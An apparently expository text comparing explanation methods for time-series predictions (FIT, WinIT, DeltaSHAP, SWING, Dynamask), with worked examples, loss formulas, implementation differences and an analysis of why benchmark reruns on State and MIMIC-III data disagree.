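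WinIT's scores don't show whether a reading raised or lowered the predicted risk, because they are computed from absolute changes. The subtraction can produce a negative score, but this only means that hiding more readings had a smaller effect than hiding fewer.

Both methods require many model runs. FIT took 353 seconds for 200 MIMIC-III patients, compared with 126 for Integrated Gradients and 5 for DeepLIFT. With 48 time steps, 31 features, a window of 10 and the three draws that Leung and colleagues used, WinIT takes about 40,000 runs per patient. KernelSHAP takes 502,400, but WinIT also needs the analyst to train the generator.

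FIT is poorly suited to models that give a single output at the end of the series. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) describes it as a method for sequence-to-sequence models, which give an output at each step. A FIT map of a 48-hour record consists of 48 explanations, one for each hour's change in the prediction. If the model predicts only after hour 48, FIT has no earlier predictions to compare. The analyst could run the model on shortened records, but these may be unlike its training data. WinIT can explain a single final prediction if its window covers the whole series, but its generator then has to forecast up to 48 hours ahead.

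### Explaining the change itself

Later methods divide the change between two predictions into signed contributions. In an MIT master's thesis, *Why did the prediction change?*, Wang (2024) proposed explaining models of event-based data through changes in feature values. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to the newest readings. It replaces a missing reading with the last known value, restores the new readings in 25 random orders, and scales the scores to add up to the total change.

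Suppose lactate and blood pressure are the only new readings. The risk is 0.3 without them, 0.7 with lactate alone, 0.5 with blood pressure alone and 0.8 with both. Adding lactate raises the risk by 0.4 without blood pressure and by 0.3 with it, so lactate scores the average, 0.35. Adding blood pressure raises the risk by 0.2 without lactate and by 0.1 with it, so blood pressure scores 0.15. The scores add up to the total rise of 0.5. If the risk had fallen, their sum would be negative.

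DeltaSHAP starts from the current hour's prediction made without the new readings, rather than from the previous hour's prediction. In the delayed example, the spike at hour 10 would raise the risk to 0.8 by hour 12 with or without the new readings, so DeltaSHAP would find no change to explain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss delayed effects.

Researchers compared DeltaSHAP with FIT and WinIT on a MIMIC-III task that predicts death within 24 hours, by removing the quarter of the newest readings that each method scored highest. The average cumulative change in the prediction was 0.0023 for DeltaSHAP, 0.0013 for FIT and 0.0010 for WinIT. DeltaSHAP took 0.02 seconds per case, compared with 0.12 for FIT and 0.30 for WinIT. But the test filled the gaps by carrying values forward, as DeltaSHAP does. When DeltaSHAP used zeros instead, its result fell to 0.0008, below both FIT and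 WinIT. FIT also had a slightly larger average change in AUC than DeltaSHAP, at 0.041 compared with 0.040.

A follow-up, *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun et al., 2025), defines a new function, the later prediction minus the earlier one, and applies existing methods to it. For SHAP or Integrated Gradients with a fixed replacement value, the result equals the difference between the maps for the two predictions. This equivalence doesn't hold for every method. Removing the readings identified by subtracting two Dynamask maps changed the output by 0.0001, compared with 0.0117 for those identified by applying Dynamask directly to the difference.

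For methods whose scores add up to the output, the change splits into three parts. Suppose a model reads the latest 48 hours and its risk rises by 0.50 from hour 60 to hour 61:

- The new readings at hour 61 contribute +0.10.
- The readings from hours 14 to 60, which are in both windows, now contribute 0.38 more than before. Delayed effects appear here.
- The readings at hour 13 have left the window. They had lowered the risk by 0.02, so losing them adds 0.02.

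*Delta-XAI* also introduces SWING, which changes the path of Integrated Gradients. The path moves through the windows the model received at earlier steps instead of shrinking the series towards zero. With three-hour windows on the heart rates 80, 80, 120 and 118, the halfway point between the two windows is 80, 100, 119. Integrated Gradients with a zero replacement would pass through 40, 60, 59 on its way to the second window, and these values are further from any the patient had.

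In the deletion test on the same MIMIC-III task, removing 50 readings and carrying earlier values forward in their place changed the output by 0.024 for SWING, 0.020 for WinIT, 0.013 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for FIT, which the researchers had to alter for this setting. SWING's advantage was less clear over a gap of 24 hours. Removing the top-scored readings changed the output more for a version of SWING without the past windows (0.046 against 0.041), but so did removing the lowest-scored readings (0.104 against 0.060), where a smaller change is better.

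In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (November 2026) compared five methods on data-centre monitoring and did not reproduce SWING's lead. They altered readings for 50 temperature predictions and measured the effect on the change in the anomaly score. Each SWING explanation takes 260 gradient calculations, so they recomputed it only when the score moved unusually, the inputs drifted or the last explanation was too old. On artificial temperature data, this meant recomputing at 8% of steps, and the average time per step fell from 63 to 10 milliseconds. Between updates, the operator sees the old map, labelled as old because it does not explain the latest change. With one measurement every ten seconds, recomputing at every step would take up less than 1% of the time, so the saving matters mainly when monitoring many streams at once.

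## How Dynamask learns a mask

FIT and WinIT hide or reveal one feature at a time, so two readings that affect the prediction only in combination can both score low. Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, searches over combinations directly, looking for a small set of readings that can reproduce the model's prediction when smoothed substitutes replace all the others. The search produces a *mask*, a table with one number between 0 and 1 for each reading, which serves as the saliency map. A value of 1 keeps the reading unchanged, 0 replaces it completely, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all the entries together in many small steps, each of which should reduce a quantity called the loss.

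### Masks for images

The idea comes from image classification. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave every pixel a mask value and replaced the masked-out pixels with an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the picture. They ran the search in two ways. *Deletion mode* looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier's score for the object collapse. *Preservation mode* looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high, by minimising

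λ × Σ m(u) − f(altered image)

where m(u) is the mask value of pixel u, f is the score and λ is a weight that the analyst chooses. The first term keeps the mask small and the second keeps the score high. Their search took 300 gradient steps per image.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that the search can go wrong. For a photograph of a cup, it produced a mask that added structured swirls along the rim, and the network stopped recognising the picture. In another image, the mask put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting a pole, as it should have. A search that sets every pixel freely tends to find off-distribution inputs like these. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by shifting the mask at random during the search, computing it at low resolution and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring pixels also caused fewer artefacts than replacing them with a constant colour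 or noise.

The weights caused a separate difficulty because the terms they combine in the loss, a class score, a pixel count and a measure of roughness, have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that changing the weights changes the mask, and that there is no clear way to compare the results. They therefore fixed the mask's *area* a, the share of the image that it keeps, and searched for the mask of that size with the highest score. Repeating the search for areas between 5% and 80% shows the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. They also built each mask from smooth blobs, so they no longer needed to penalise roughness.

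Crabbé and van der Schaar kept Fong and colleagues' fixed mask area and search for the smallest area that suffices, but made two changes for time series. First, Dynamask smooths each feature's mask values only along time, because features such as lactate and heart rate in MIMIC-III have no natural order, unlike the pixels in a picture. Second, it aims to reproduce the model's original output instead of maximising a score. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, keeping about 15% of a picture gave a higher score than the whole picture. Dynamask would count that increase as an error, just as it would a decrease.

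### Three ways to fade a reading

A *perturbation operator* is the rule that turns a series and a mask into an altered series. The mask value m(t, i) controls only the reading x(t, i). At m = 1 the reading stays as it is, and as m falls the reading changes smoothly, so that the search can compute gradients. Crabbé and van der Schaar give three operators that draw the replacement from the same feature at other time steps:

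- *Temporal Gaussian blur* replaces the reading with a weighted average of the feature's series. Step s has the weight exp(−(t − s)² / 2σ²), where σ = σ_max × (1 − m). The lower the mask value, the wider the blur.
- *Fade to moving average* gives m × x(t, i) + (1 − m) × μ, where μ is the average of the reading and its W neighbours on each side.
- *Fade to past average* uses the same formula, but μ is the average of the reading and the W readings before it.

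For the earlier heart rates of 80, 80, 120 and 118, the moving average at hour 3 with one neighbour on each side is (80 + 120 + 118) / 3 = 106. A mask value of 0.25 changes the value at hour 3 to 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 106 = 109.5. The table shows the altered value at hour 3 under all three operators, with W = 1 and σ_max = 1.

| Mask value at hour 3 | Gaussian blur | Fade to moving average | Fade to past average |
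|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 115.5 | 113 | 110 |
| 0.25 | 110.1 | 109.5 | 105 |
| 0 | 106.8 | 106 | 100 |

A mask value of 0 does not fully remove a reading, because the averages include the reading itself. The 120 has a weight of one third in the moving average and one half in the past average. A wider window lowers these weights but also brings in hours less relevant to hour 3.

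The past average suits models that give an output at every step, because it uses no later values. A moving average at hour 3 includes the 118 from hour 4, so the altered series would carry information from hour 4 into the prediction for hour 3.

All three operators leave a feature unchanged where its value stays constant, so the search cannot measure how much the model depends on a patient's age or on the middle of a long run of carried-forward blood test results.

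### The three terms of the loss

Dynamask minimises

L(M) = L_error + λ_a × L_area + λ_c × L_jump

*The error term* measures how much altering the series changes the prediction. It compares the model's new output with its original output, so it doesn't require the true label. For a model that predicts a number, the term is the squared difference. For a classifier, it is the cross-entropy −Σ p ln q, where p is the original probability of each outcome and q is the new one. If the model predicts a risk of 0.8 from a patient's original series and 0.5 from the altered one, the cross-entropy is 0.69. If the altered risk is also 0.8, it is 0.50. The cross-entropy doesn't fall to zero even when the altered series reproduces the original prediction, and its lowest possible value differs between patients.

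*The area term* fixes the size of the mask. The analyst sorts all the mask values in ascending order and compares them with a target list r_a, in which a share a of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros:

L_area = ‖sorted(M) − r_a‖²

For the mask (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and an area of 0.25, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 0, 1. The term is the sum of squared differences, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Because the values are sorted, the term depends only on how many readings the mask keeps, not which ones.

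The area term also pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. The mask (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has the same sum, 1.6, so the 2017 size penalty would be equal for both masks. The area term is 0.84 for the uniform mask and 0.22 for the other, which is much closer to selecting one reading.

*The jump term* adds up the changes in each feature's mask from one step to the next:

L_jump = Σ |m(t+1, i) − m(t, i)|

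Dynamask's penalty on changes in the mask over time favours masks that keep unbroken stretches. A block of kept hours in the middle of the series adds 2 to the penalty however long it is, because the mask rises once and falls once. With an area of 0.1, a MIMIC-III mask keeps about 150 readings. These would add about 300 to the penalty as isolated hours, but only 30 as 15 blocks of ten hours. The penalty helps if the model responds to sustained changes, but it makes a brief signal harder to pick out. On the State data, the relevant reading moves between features 2 and 3 whenever the hidden state changes, so a correct mask adds 2 to the penalty at every change.

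The jump term brings back part of the problem that Fong and colleagues had removed, because the analyst again has to weigh smoothness against prediction error. A larger λ_c gives a different mask, and there is no rule for deciding which mask is better. With λ_c = 0, only the perturbation operator uses the order of the readings.

### The optimisation loop

The search for a mask of one given area runs as follows:

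1. Set every mask value to 0.5 and write down the target list r_a.
2. Apply the operator to the series and run the model on the result.
3. Compute the loss, then use a backward pass through the model and the operator to find how each mask value affects it. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Move each mask value a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
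6. Multiply the area weight λ_a by a constant slightly above 1, and go back to step 2.

Crabbé and van der Schaar typically repeat this about 1,000 times. In most of their experiments, the area weight grows a thousandfold in total, or about 0.7% per step. In the State test, it grows a hundredfold.

The heart-rate example shows why the weight should start small. The model outputs hour 3 minus hour 2, and the operator fades to the moving average with W = 1, so the replacements are 93.3 at hour 2 and 106 at hour 3. With mask values m2 and m3, the output on the altered series is

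12.7 + 13.3 × m2 + 14 × m3

At the start, with both values at 0.5, the output is 26.3 instead of 40. The gradient of the squared error is −364 for m2, −383 for m3, and zero for hours 1 and 4, so a descent step raises the mask values for hours 2 and 3 and leaves the others unchanged.

Now suppose the area is 0.5, so the target is two zeros and two ones. All four mask values are tied, and a sorting routine that keeps ties in their original order assigns the zeros to hours 1 and 2 and the ones to hours 3 and 4. With λ_a = 0.5, the area term adds only ±0.5 to each gradient. The mask values for hours 2 and 3 rise first and take the top two ranks, and the area term then pushes those for hours 1 and 4 down to zero. With λ_a = 1,000 from the start, the area term adds +1,000 to the gradient for hour 2, far more than the −364 from the error. The search therefore lowers the mask value for hour 2, and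 with small steps it ends up selecting hours 3 and 4, though hour 4 has no effect on the output. If the weight grows gradually, the prediction error ranks the readings before the area term forces each mask value towards 0 or 1.

### The sign in the printed algorithm

In the printed version of step 4, Crabbé and van der Schaar add the gradient of the loss to the mask. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises, so it has to be subtracted to find the mask that minimises the loss. For the mask (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the gradient of the area term is (0.2, −0.2, 0.4, 0.8). Subtracting a tenth of it gives (0.08, 0.92, 0.16, 0.32) and lowers the area term from 0.22 to 0.14. Adding a tenth gives (0.12, 0.88, 0.24, 0.48) and raises it to 0.32.

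Related code updates the mask in the correct direction. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, which implements the 2019 image method, computes the score minus the area penalty and increases it by taking a descent step on its negative. A re-implementation of Dynamask in the open-source library time_interpret minimises the loss with Adam, a standard optimiser that subtracts gradients. The plus sign in the Dynamask paper is very probably a misprint, but anyone implementing the method from the paper should check that the loss falls.

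The implementations also differ in ways that can change the masks. The table compares the settings in the Dynamask paper with the defaults in time_interpret's *Attribution Models* and in Facebook's image code.

| Setting | Dynamask paper | time_interpret defaults | Facebook's image code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mask value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Length of the search | About 1,000 steps | 100 passes over the data | 800 steps |
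| Growth of the area weight | 1,000-fold in most tests | 100-fold | About 16-fold |
| Smoothness | Jump penalty | Jump penalty switched off | Built into the mask |
| Replacement | Any of the three operators | Fade to moving average | Gaussian blur |

A user who runs the library with its defaults gets a shorter search without the jump penalty. Penalty weights also don't transfer easily between programs, because the area term in the paper sums the squared differences, while Facebook's code averages them. On a MIMIC-III table, the same λ_a would be 1,488 times weaker with averaging.

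### The smallest sufficient mask

The loop needs an area, and the analyst rarely knows how many readings matter. If the area is too small, the mask has to drop readings that the prediction depends on. If it is too large, the mask fills the spare places with readings that make no difference. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit one mask for each of several areas and keep the smallest whose error is below a threshold ε:

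a* = min { a : L_error(M_a) < ε }

The result is called the *extremal mask*. The table shows this calculation for the heart-rate model, whose original output is 40, under two of the operators with W = 1. The mask values are rounded to 0 or 1.

| Area | Best mask, moving average | Output | Best mask, past average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 26.7 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 40 |
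| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 40 | Hour 3 and any other hour | 40 |

If ε = 1, replacing values with the moving average gives an extremal mask that selects hours 2 and 3, the two ends of the jump, which one-at-a-time occlusion missed in the first example. With the past average, hour 3 alone is enough, because the value at hour 2 equals its past average. The learned mask therefore still depends on the replacement value.

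The definition assumes that the loop finds the best mask of each size, but gradient descent is only guaranteed to approach a mask that small changes can't improve. The search also restarts from 0.5 for each area, so a reading in the mask for 10% may be missing from the mask for 20%.

A single cross-entropy threshold is stricter for some patients than for others, because the lowest possible error depends on the original risk. That minimum is 0.50 for a patient with an original risk of 0.8 and 0.69 for a patient with a risk of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would accept some imperfect masks for the first patient and reject every mask for the second, including one that reproduces the prediction exactly. Subtracting each patient's lowest possible error before applying the threshold would solve this, and would give the KL divergence that FIT uses.

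The version in time_interpret, whose Python package is called tint, chooses the area differently. It fits masks for many series and areas in parallel, adds up the prediction error over all the series for each area, and returns the masks for the area with the lowest total. All the series in one call therefore share an area, even if one patient's prediction depends on a single reading and another's on hundreds. This method also tends to choose large areas, since keeping more readings usually reproduces the prediction better, so the chosen area depends heavily on which areas are tried. An example in the library's documentation tries ten, from 0.25 to 0.34.

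### Preservation and deletion modes

The losses above are for preservation mode. In deletion mode, a high mask value marks a reading for removal, so the operator takes 1 − m instead of m. The error term gets a minus sign because the goal is now to find the few readings whose removal changes the prediction most. The area and jump terms stay the same.

The modes can give different results when readings can substitute for each other. Suppose a network has learned a smooth version of the alarm rule, whose output is near 1 if the heart rate exceeds 100 at hour 3 or hour 4. The operator fades to the past average with W = 3, using fewer hours at the start of the series. The replacements are 93.3 at hour 3 and 99.5 at hour 4, both below 100.

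In preservation mode, keeping either hour keeps the alarm on, so the smallest sufficient mask contains only one of them. In deletion mode, removing one hour leaves the alarm on, so the smallest effective deletion contains both. If the rule had instead required a high heart rate at both hours, preservation would keep both, and deleting either one would turn off the alarm. A doctor who sees a single marked hour can't tell, without knowing the mode, whether other readings would have sufficed or whether that hour was indispensable.

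Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which maximises the score from the kept region minus the score from everything else. With the original alarm rule, the hybrid would keep both hours 3 and 4, because keeping only hour 3 leaves hour 4 in the rest of the series. Both scores are then near 1, and their difference is near 0.

Deletion mode has a weakness with classifiers because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the original risk is 0.8, the cross-entropy is 0.69 when the altered risk is 0.5 and 5.5 when it is 0.001. The search therefore gains most from driving the output to an extreme, and Fong and Vedaldi found artefacts in this kind of search. Preservation mode has a fixed target, the original prediction, so the search gains less from strange inputs. This mode can still produce off-distribution inputs, such as a few kept readings in an otherwise smoothed record.

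### Mask information and mask entropy

To compare masks, Crabbé and van der Schaar define two measures over any set A of readings:

Information: I(A) = −Σ ln(1 − m)

Entropy: S(A) = −Σ [m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

where both sums run over the readings in A. The definitions treat m as the probability that a reading matters. Information is then the surprise at learning that none of the readings in A matters after all, if we take the readings as independent. It is zero for a mask value of 0 and grows without limit as the value approaches 1. Entropy measures how undecided the mask is. A value of 0 or 1 adds nothing, and a value of 0.5 adds the maximum, 0.693.

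Their example has two masks over ten readings.

| Mask | Information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Three values of 0.9, seven of 0 | 3 × 2.30 = 6.9 | 3 × 0.325 = 0.98 |
| Ten values of 0.5 | 10 × 0.693 = 6.9 | 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 |

Both masks assign the same total importance, but the one with three high values shows clearly where that importance lies. Its entropy is about seven times lower, so a doctor would find it much easier to read.

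Mask information is hard to use when a value is exactly 1, because −ln(0) is infinite. Step 5 of the loop can produce such values, and rescaling another method's map so that its top score is 1 always does. An analyst then has to cap the values, and the choice of cap affects the result. A reading capped at 0.999 adds 6.9 to the total, as much as all ten readings in the second mask, while one capped at 0.99999 adds 11.5.

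Low entropy does not show that a mask is right, since a mask that keeps three readings chosen at random and drops the rest has an entropy of zero. Dynamask's area term pushes mask values towards 0 and 1, so its masks will tend to have low entropy whatever model they explain. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such term, so differences in entropy between them and Dynamask mostly reflect this difference in design.

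### What the design allows and excludes

Dynamask changes all the readings together, so it can assign importance to two readings that matter only in combination, such as the two ends of the jump. It doesn't need labels or a generator trained on other patients, which FIT and WinIT require. With ten areas and 1,000 steps each, explaining one MIMIC-III patient takes 10,000 forward and backward passes, compared with about 40,000 model runs for WinIT, although a backward pass takes more computation than an ordinary run.

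Dynamask needs gradients through the model, which excludes models that an analyst can only query for predictions. It also excludes decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The method works with recurrent networks, but the gradients for early hours pass through the same long product that makes saliency fade. Fading can affect the search for a mask, because the error term may raise an early reading's mask value so slowly that the value falls below the area cut-off first. It does not change which mask has the lowest loss, since the loss depends only on outputs.

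The scores are unsigned, so a mask value of 1 on a falling blood pressure means that the prediction depends on that reading, not that the reading raised the risk. In preservation mode, the mask has to keep readings that lower the risk as well as those that raise it, because dropping either would move the output away from the original.

Dynamask also fits each mask to a single series. The search for one patient's mask reuses nothing from earlier patients, and the mask can adapt to quirks in the network's response to that one record. Fong and Vedaldi addressed this problem for images with random shifts, which favor masks that still work when moved slightly, but Dynamask has no such step.

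Dynamask's replacements are based on the assumption that the information lies in local changes. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) argues that this assumption is reasonable for images, where nearby pixels carry the relevant information, but doubtful for time series, which can have long-term dependencies. It proposes learning the replacement values as well as the mask.

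The problem is most obvious for models that respond to a level. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 120 throughout the 48 hours and a model reports a high risk for that reason. Every average of the series is 120, so no mask changes the record. The error is at its minimum even when the mask keeps nothing, so the error term has no influence on which readings the mask selects. For any area above zero, the area term and the order of tied values determine what the mask selects, and the map may mark hours of the heart rate or of some other feature that the model ignores. Replacing the heart rate with the training-set average would have revealed the model's dependence on it.

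Finally, a nearly binary mask doesn't show how much each selected reading matters. If lactate accounts for most of a risk score and temperature for a small but necessary part, both can end up with a value of 1. The masks for different areas recover some of this information. Fong and colleagues note that as the area grows, their method reveals parts of the image in order of decreasing importance, so an analyst could rank readings by the smallest area at which each enters the mask. This requires keeping all the fitted masks instead of only the smallest sufficient one, and the ranking is reliable only if readings that enter at a small area stay in the mask at larger ones.

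## How Dynamask performed in its own tests and in later reruns

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a formula whose inputs they had chosen, on the State data and on MIMIC-III, and it outperformed the other methods each time. Two later papers reran the State test and reported very different scores, both for Dynamask and for the methods it had beaten.

### A formula in place of a network

In the first test the model was a formula, so the readings it used were known exactly. Each artificial series had 50 steps and 50 features, and every value depended partly on the three before it. The formula added up the squares of a chosen group of features at each step within a chosen period, and its output was zero at all other steps. One version used 5 features over 25 steps and the other used 25 features over 5 steps, so both depended on 125 of the 2,500 readings.

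Precision (AUP) was close to 1 for Dynamask and the methods it was compared with, including occlusion, Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values. Dynamask's recall (AUR) was 0.58 in one version and 0.68 in the other, compared with about 0.14 to 0.16 for the rest.

The competing methods' low recall does not mean that they missed relevant readings, because AUR is the average rescaled score of the relevant readings. For this formula, Integrated Gradients with a replacement value of zero gives each relevant reading x a score of x², its exact contribution to the output, and gives every other reading zero. If the values follow a bell curve, the largest of 125 squares is typically about eight times the average square, so the average relevant reading scores about one eighth after rescaling. This perfectly accurate map therefore gets an AUR of about 0.13.

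Dynamask's area term pushes kept readings towards 1 regardless of how much each adds to the output, which raises AUR. The difference matters to someone looking at the map. If a display marks only readings that reach half the top score, Integrated Gradients marks about 6 of the 125, while a nearly binary mask with Dynamask's recall marks around 70 to 85. The test shows that Dynamask produces a more even map, but it gives no evidence that Dynamask locates the relevant readings better, because the other methods located them too.

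### Three sets of scores on the State data

The State test uses a trained GRU, a recurrent network with gates like those of an LSTM. The answer key marks one of the three readings at each step as relevant. On these data, Crabbé and van der Schaar reported a precision of 0.88 for Dynamask, against 0.56 for Integrated Gradients and 0.49 for LIME.

In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023), Enguehard reran the older methods to compare them with a new mask method. Jang and colleagues did the same in 2025 when they tested TIMING. The table gives AUP first and AUR second.

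| Method | Original test, 2021 | Rerun, 2023 | Rerun, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.711 / 0.763 | 0.335 / 0.506 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.918 / 0.454 | – |
| LIME | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.932 / 0.438 | 0.944 / 0.333 |
| FIT | – | 0.421 / 0.549 | 0.483 / 0.607 |

In the original 2021 test, LIME was less precise than Dynamask and among the least precise methods. In both reruns it is more precise than Dynamask, by 0.22 in one and 0.61 in the other. LIME's precision is nearly the same in the two reruns and FIT's is roughly the same, but Dynamask's differs more between them than between the original test and the 2023 rerun. FIT's low scores are less surprising, because it scores the moments when a prediction shifts, while this answer key counts a reading as relevant at every step, even when nothing has changed.

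In a footnote, Enguehard attributes the gap to faults in the original code, which users had reported as issues 4, 8 and 9 in Dynamask's public repository. This list does not show how much each fault changed the scores, and faults in the 2021 code cannot explain why the 2023 and 2025 figures for Dynamask differ from each other.

Fan, Cadigan and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2023 comparison on artificial and real data in *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*. They found discrepancies but generally supported the comparison's main conclusions. Those conclusions concern Enguehard's own method, so the study only indirectly supports the ranking of the older methods.

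### What rescaling does to signed scores

Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale scores before computing AUP and AUR, without first taking absolute values. For a method with signed scores, a strongly negative score therefore counts as the least important in the map.

That is a problem on the State data because the relevant reading usually raises the probability of a "yes" in the first hidden state, where it is positive, and lowers it in the second, where it is negative. Suppose a method explains the "yes" output perfectly, with scores of +1 and −1 for the relevant readings and 0 for all others.

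| Reading | Signed score | Rescaled with its sign | Rescaled absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 in the first state | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 3 in the second state | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All other readings | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With absolute values, AUP and AUR are both 1. With signs, if we take one step from each state, the method selects feature 2 and all four irrelevant readings at any threshold up to 0.5, for a precision of one fifth. Above 0.5 it selects only feature 2, for a precision of 1. AUP is therefore 0.6 and AUR is 0.5, although the map contains no errors. The original figures for LIME, 0.49 and 0.50, are not far from these.

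The 0.78 recall that Crabbé and van der Schaar reported for Integrated Gradients cannot come from such a symmetrical map, but a lopsided one could produce it. Suppose that nearly all the relevant readings score above zero, and that a few strongly negative scores elsewhere lift the ignored readings to 0.6 after rescaling. Up to a threshold of 0.6 the method then selects almost everything, with a precision of one third. If we take the 2023 figures of 0.918 and 0.454 as the scores without this shift, the shifted ones are:

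AUP = 0.6 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.918 = 0.57

AUR = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.454 = 0.78

The original test reported 0.56 and 0.78. Reproducing two results by adjusting one number is suggestive but not proof. The same calculation fails for LIME, where matching the recall of 0.50 would give a precision of 0.87 instead of 0.49. Rescaling could explain much of the gap for the signed methods, but the published figures alone aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the code faults.

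### Why Dynamask's own scores fell

Signs cannot explain the fall in Dynamask's scores, since mask values are never negative. The size of the mask probably explains part of it. If we treat each mask as made only of zeros and ones, AUP and AUR together imply how many of the 600 readings it kept:

- In the original test, the mask kept about 159 readings (27%), of which 140 were relevant.
- In the 2023 rerun, it kept about 215 (36%), of which 153 were relevant.
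- In the 2025 rerun, it kept about 302 (50%), of which 101 were relevant.

The 2023 mask found slightly more of the 200 relevant readings and included many more irrelevant ones, as a mask with a larger area would. In the 2025 figures, by contrast, Dynamask got an AUP of 0.335 and an AUR of 0.506, close to the roughly 0.333 and 0.5 that a table of random numbers between 0 and 1 would get on this answer key.

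The network is unlikely to have ignored the rule that generated the labels, because LIME's precision on the same data was 0.944. Something else probably explains Dynamask's poor match with the answer key. Jang and colleagues also removed the 10% of readings that each method scored highest, one at a time, and added up the changes in the prediction. The total was 0.163 for LIME and 0.052 for Dynamask, so Dynamask's top-scored readings also affected the prediction less. The most likely explanation is that the search for the mask failed in that run. A search that stops too early would leave the mask values close to their starting point of 0.5, and rescaling would then stretch small, nearly random differences across the whole range.

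Differences in settings can easily cause this. By default, the version in tint runs a shorter search than the original, and the full search is slow enough to make the shorter one tempting. Crabbé and van der Schaar report fitting times of 3.58, 15.7, 20.7 and 49.8 seconds per input. At those speeds, explaining all 22,988 MIMIC-III admissions one after another would take between 23 hours and 13 days.

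The choice of areas in the original test also gave Dynamask an advantage. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried areas between 0.15 and 0.35, and the true share of relevant readings is one third, so the mask started with a good estimate of how many readings to select. Integrated Gradients and LIME, as used here, have no setting for this information, and an analyst explaining a real model wouldn't have it either.

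### A threshold that no mask can reach

The paper counts a mask as sufficient if its error is below ε, and for the State test it sets ε to 0.9 times the error of the unaltered input. No mask can meet this condition with the cross-entropy error that the paper defines for classifiers.

The unaltered input reproduces the original prediction, so its cross-entropy is the lowest possible. For an original probability of 0.8, that minimum is 0.50, above the threshold of 0.45. Summing the errors over 200 steps doesn't help, because each step has its own minimum.

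A factor slightly above 1 would make sense. With 1.1, the threshold in this example would be 0.55, and the rule would accept any altered probability between about 0.66 and 0.90. The printed factor could also work if the program used an error based only on the class the model originally favoured. The unaltered error would then be −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and the threshold 0.20, which a mask meets by raising the probability to at least 0.82. But the rule would accept only masks that make the network more confident than it was on the real series, whereas Dynamask aims to reproduce the original prediction.

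If the program did use the printed rule, it needed a fallback for when no mask qualifies, such as taking the mask with the lowest error. Like the rule in tint, that fallback would favour areas near the top of the range, which on the State data is close to the true share. Anyone who follows the paper has to guess the rule, and the guess affects both AUP and AUR.

### MIMIC-III and the choice of mode

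The MIMIC-III mortality task has no ground truth for which readings matter, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced each method's top-scored readings with the feature's average over the 48 hours and measured how much the predictions changed. Replacing Dynamask's top readings changed them most.

For this test they used Dynamask in deletion mode, which optimises for nearly what the test measures. The result shows that the search succeeds at its own goal, which is useful to an analyst who wants the readings it looks for. It is weaker evidence that Dynamask's map describes the network better than other methods' maps do, since none of those methods optimises for the test. Preservation mode could give a different ranking. In the alarm example, it keeps only one of the two high heart rates, and removing that one changes nothing.

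Deletion mode is also easy to implement incorrectly. In tint, this mode returns 1 minus the learned mask, so that high values mark the readings to delete. But the step that chooses among areas still picks the lowest loss, which appears to be the distance between the two predictions without the sign reversed. If so, the code would return the area whose deletion changed the prediction least. Users can avoid the problem by fitting one area at a time.

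Enguehard's rerun removed 20% of the input, about 300 of the 1,488 readings, and replaced it with either averages or zeros. With both replacements, between 96.8% and 99.6% of predictions stayed the same for the older methods, including Dynamask. Jang and colleagues found similar results using zeros, with Dynamask and Integrated Gradients both at 97.4%. These figures do not show Dynamask's original lead.

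The measure is too coarse for these percentages to show that all the maps are poor. It counts a prediction as changed only if the risk crosses 0.5, so a fall from 0.45 to 0.05 would not count, although a doctor would care about it. If the network gives a risk above 0.5 to only 4 patients in 100, a deletion that takes all four below 0.5 still leaves 96% of predictions the same.

The sign of a score also affects removal tests. If one reading raised the risk by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, removing both changes nothing, even though a map that lists both as important is correct. Jang and colleagues removed 10% of the readings according to Integrated Gradients, using the same network and scores with two rankings. When they ranked the readings by absolute score, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 85.5% when they ranked them by signed score. An unsigned method such as Dynamask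 can only be compared with the absolute ranking, so a table that mixes the two kinds of ranking will favour the signed one.

### Which of the original results survive

Dynamask's high recall is the result that held up best. It was well above LIME's in the original test and in both reruns, but it is a weak result by itself, because it partly reflects masks with values close to 1, and in the 2025 rerun it was no higher than random numbers would score. The reruns do not support the claim that Dynamask is more precise than Integrated Gradients and LIME. Two contradict it for LIME and one for Integrated Gradients, and the original comparison may have rescaled the other methods' scores in a way that hid correct answers.

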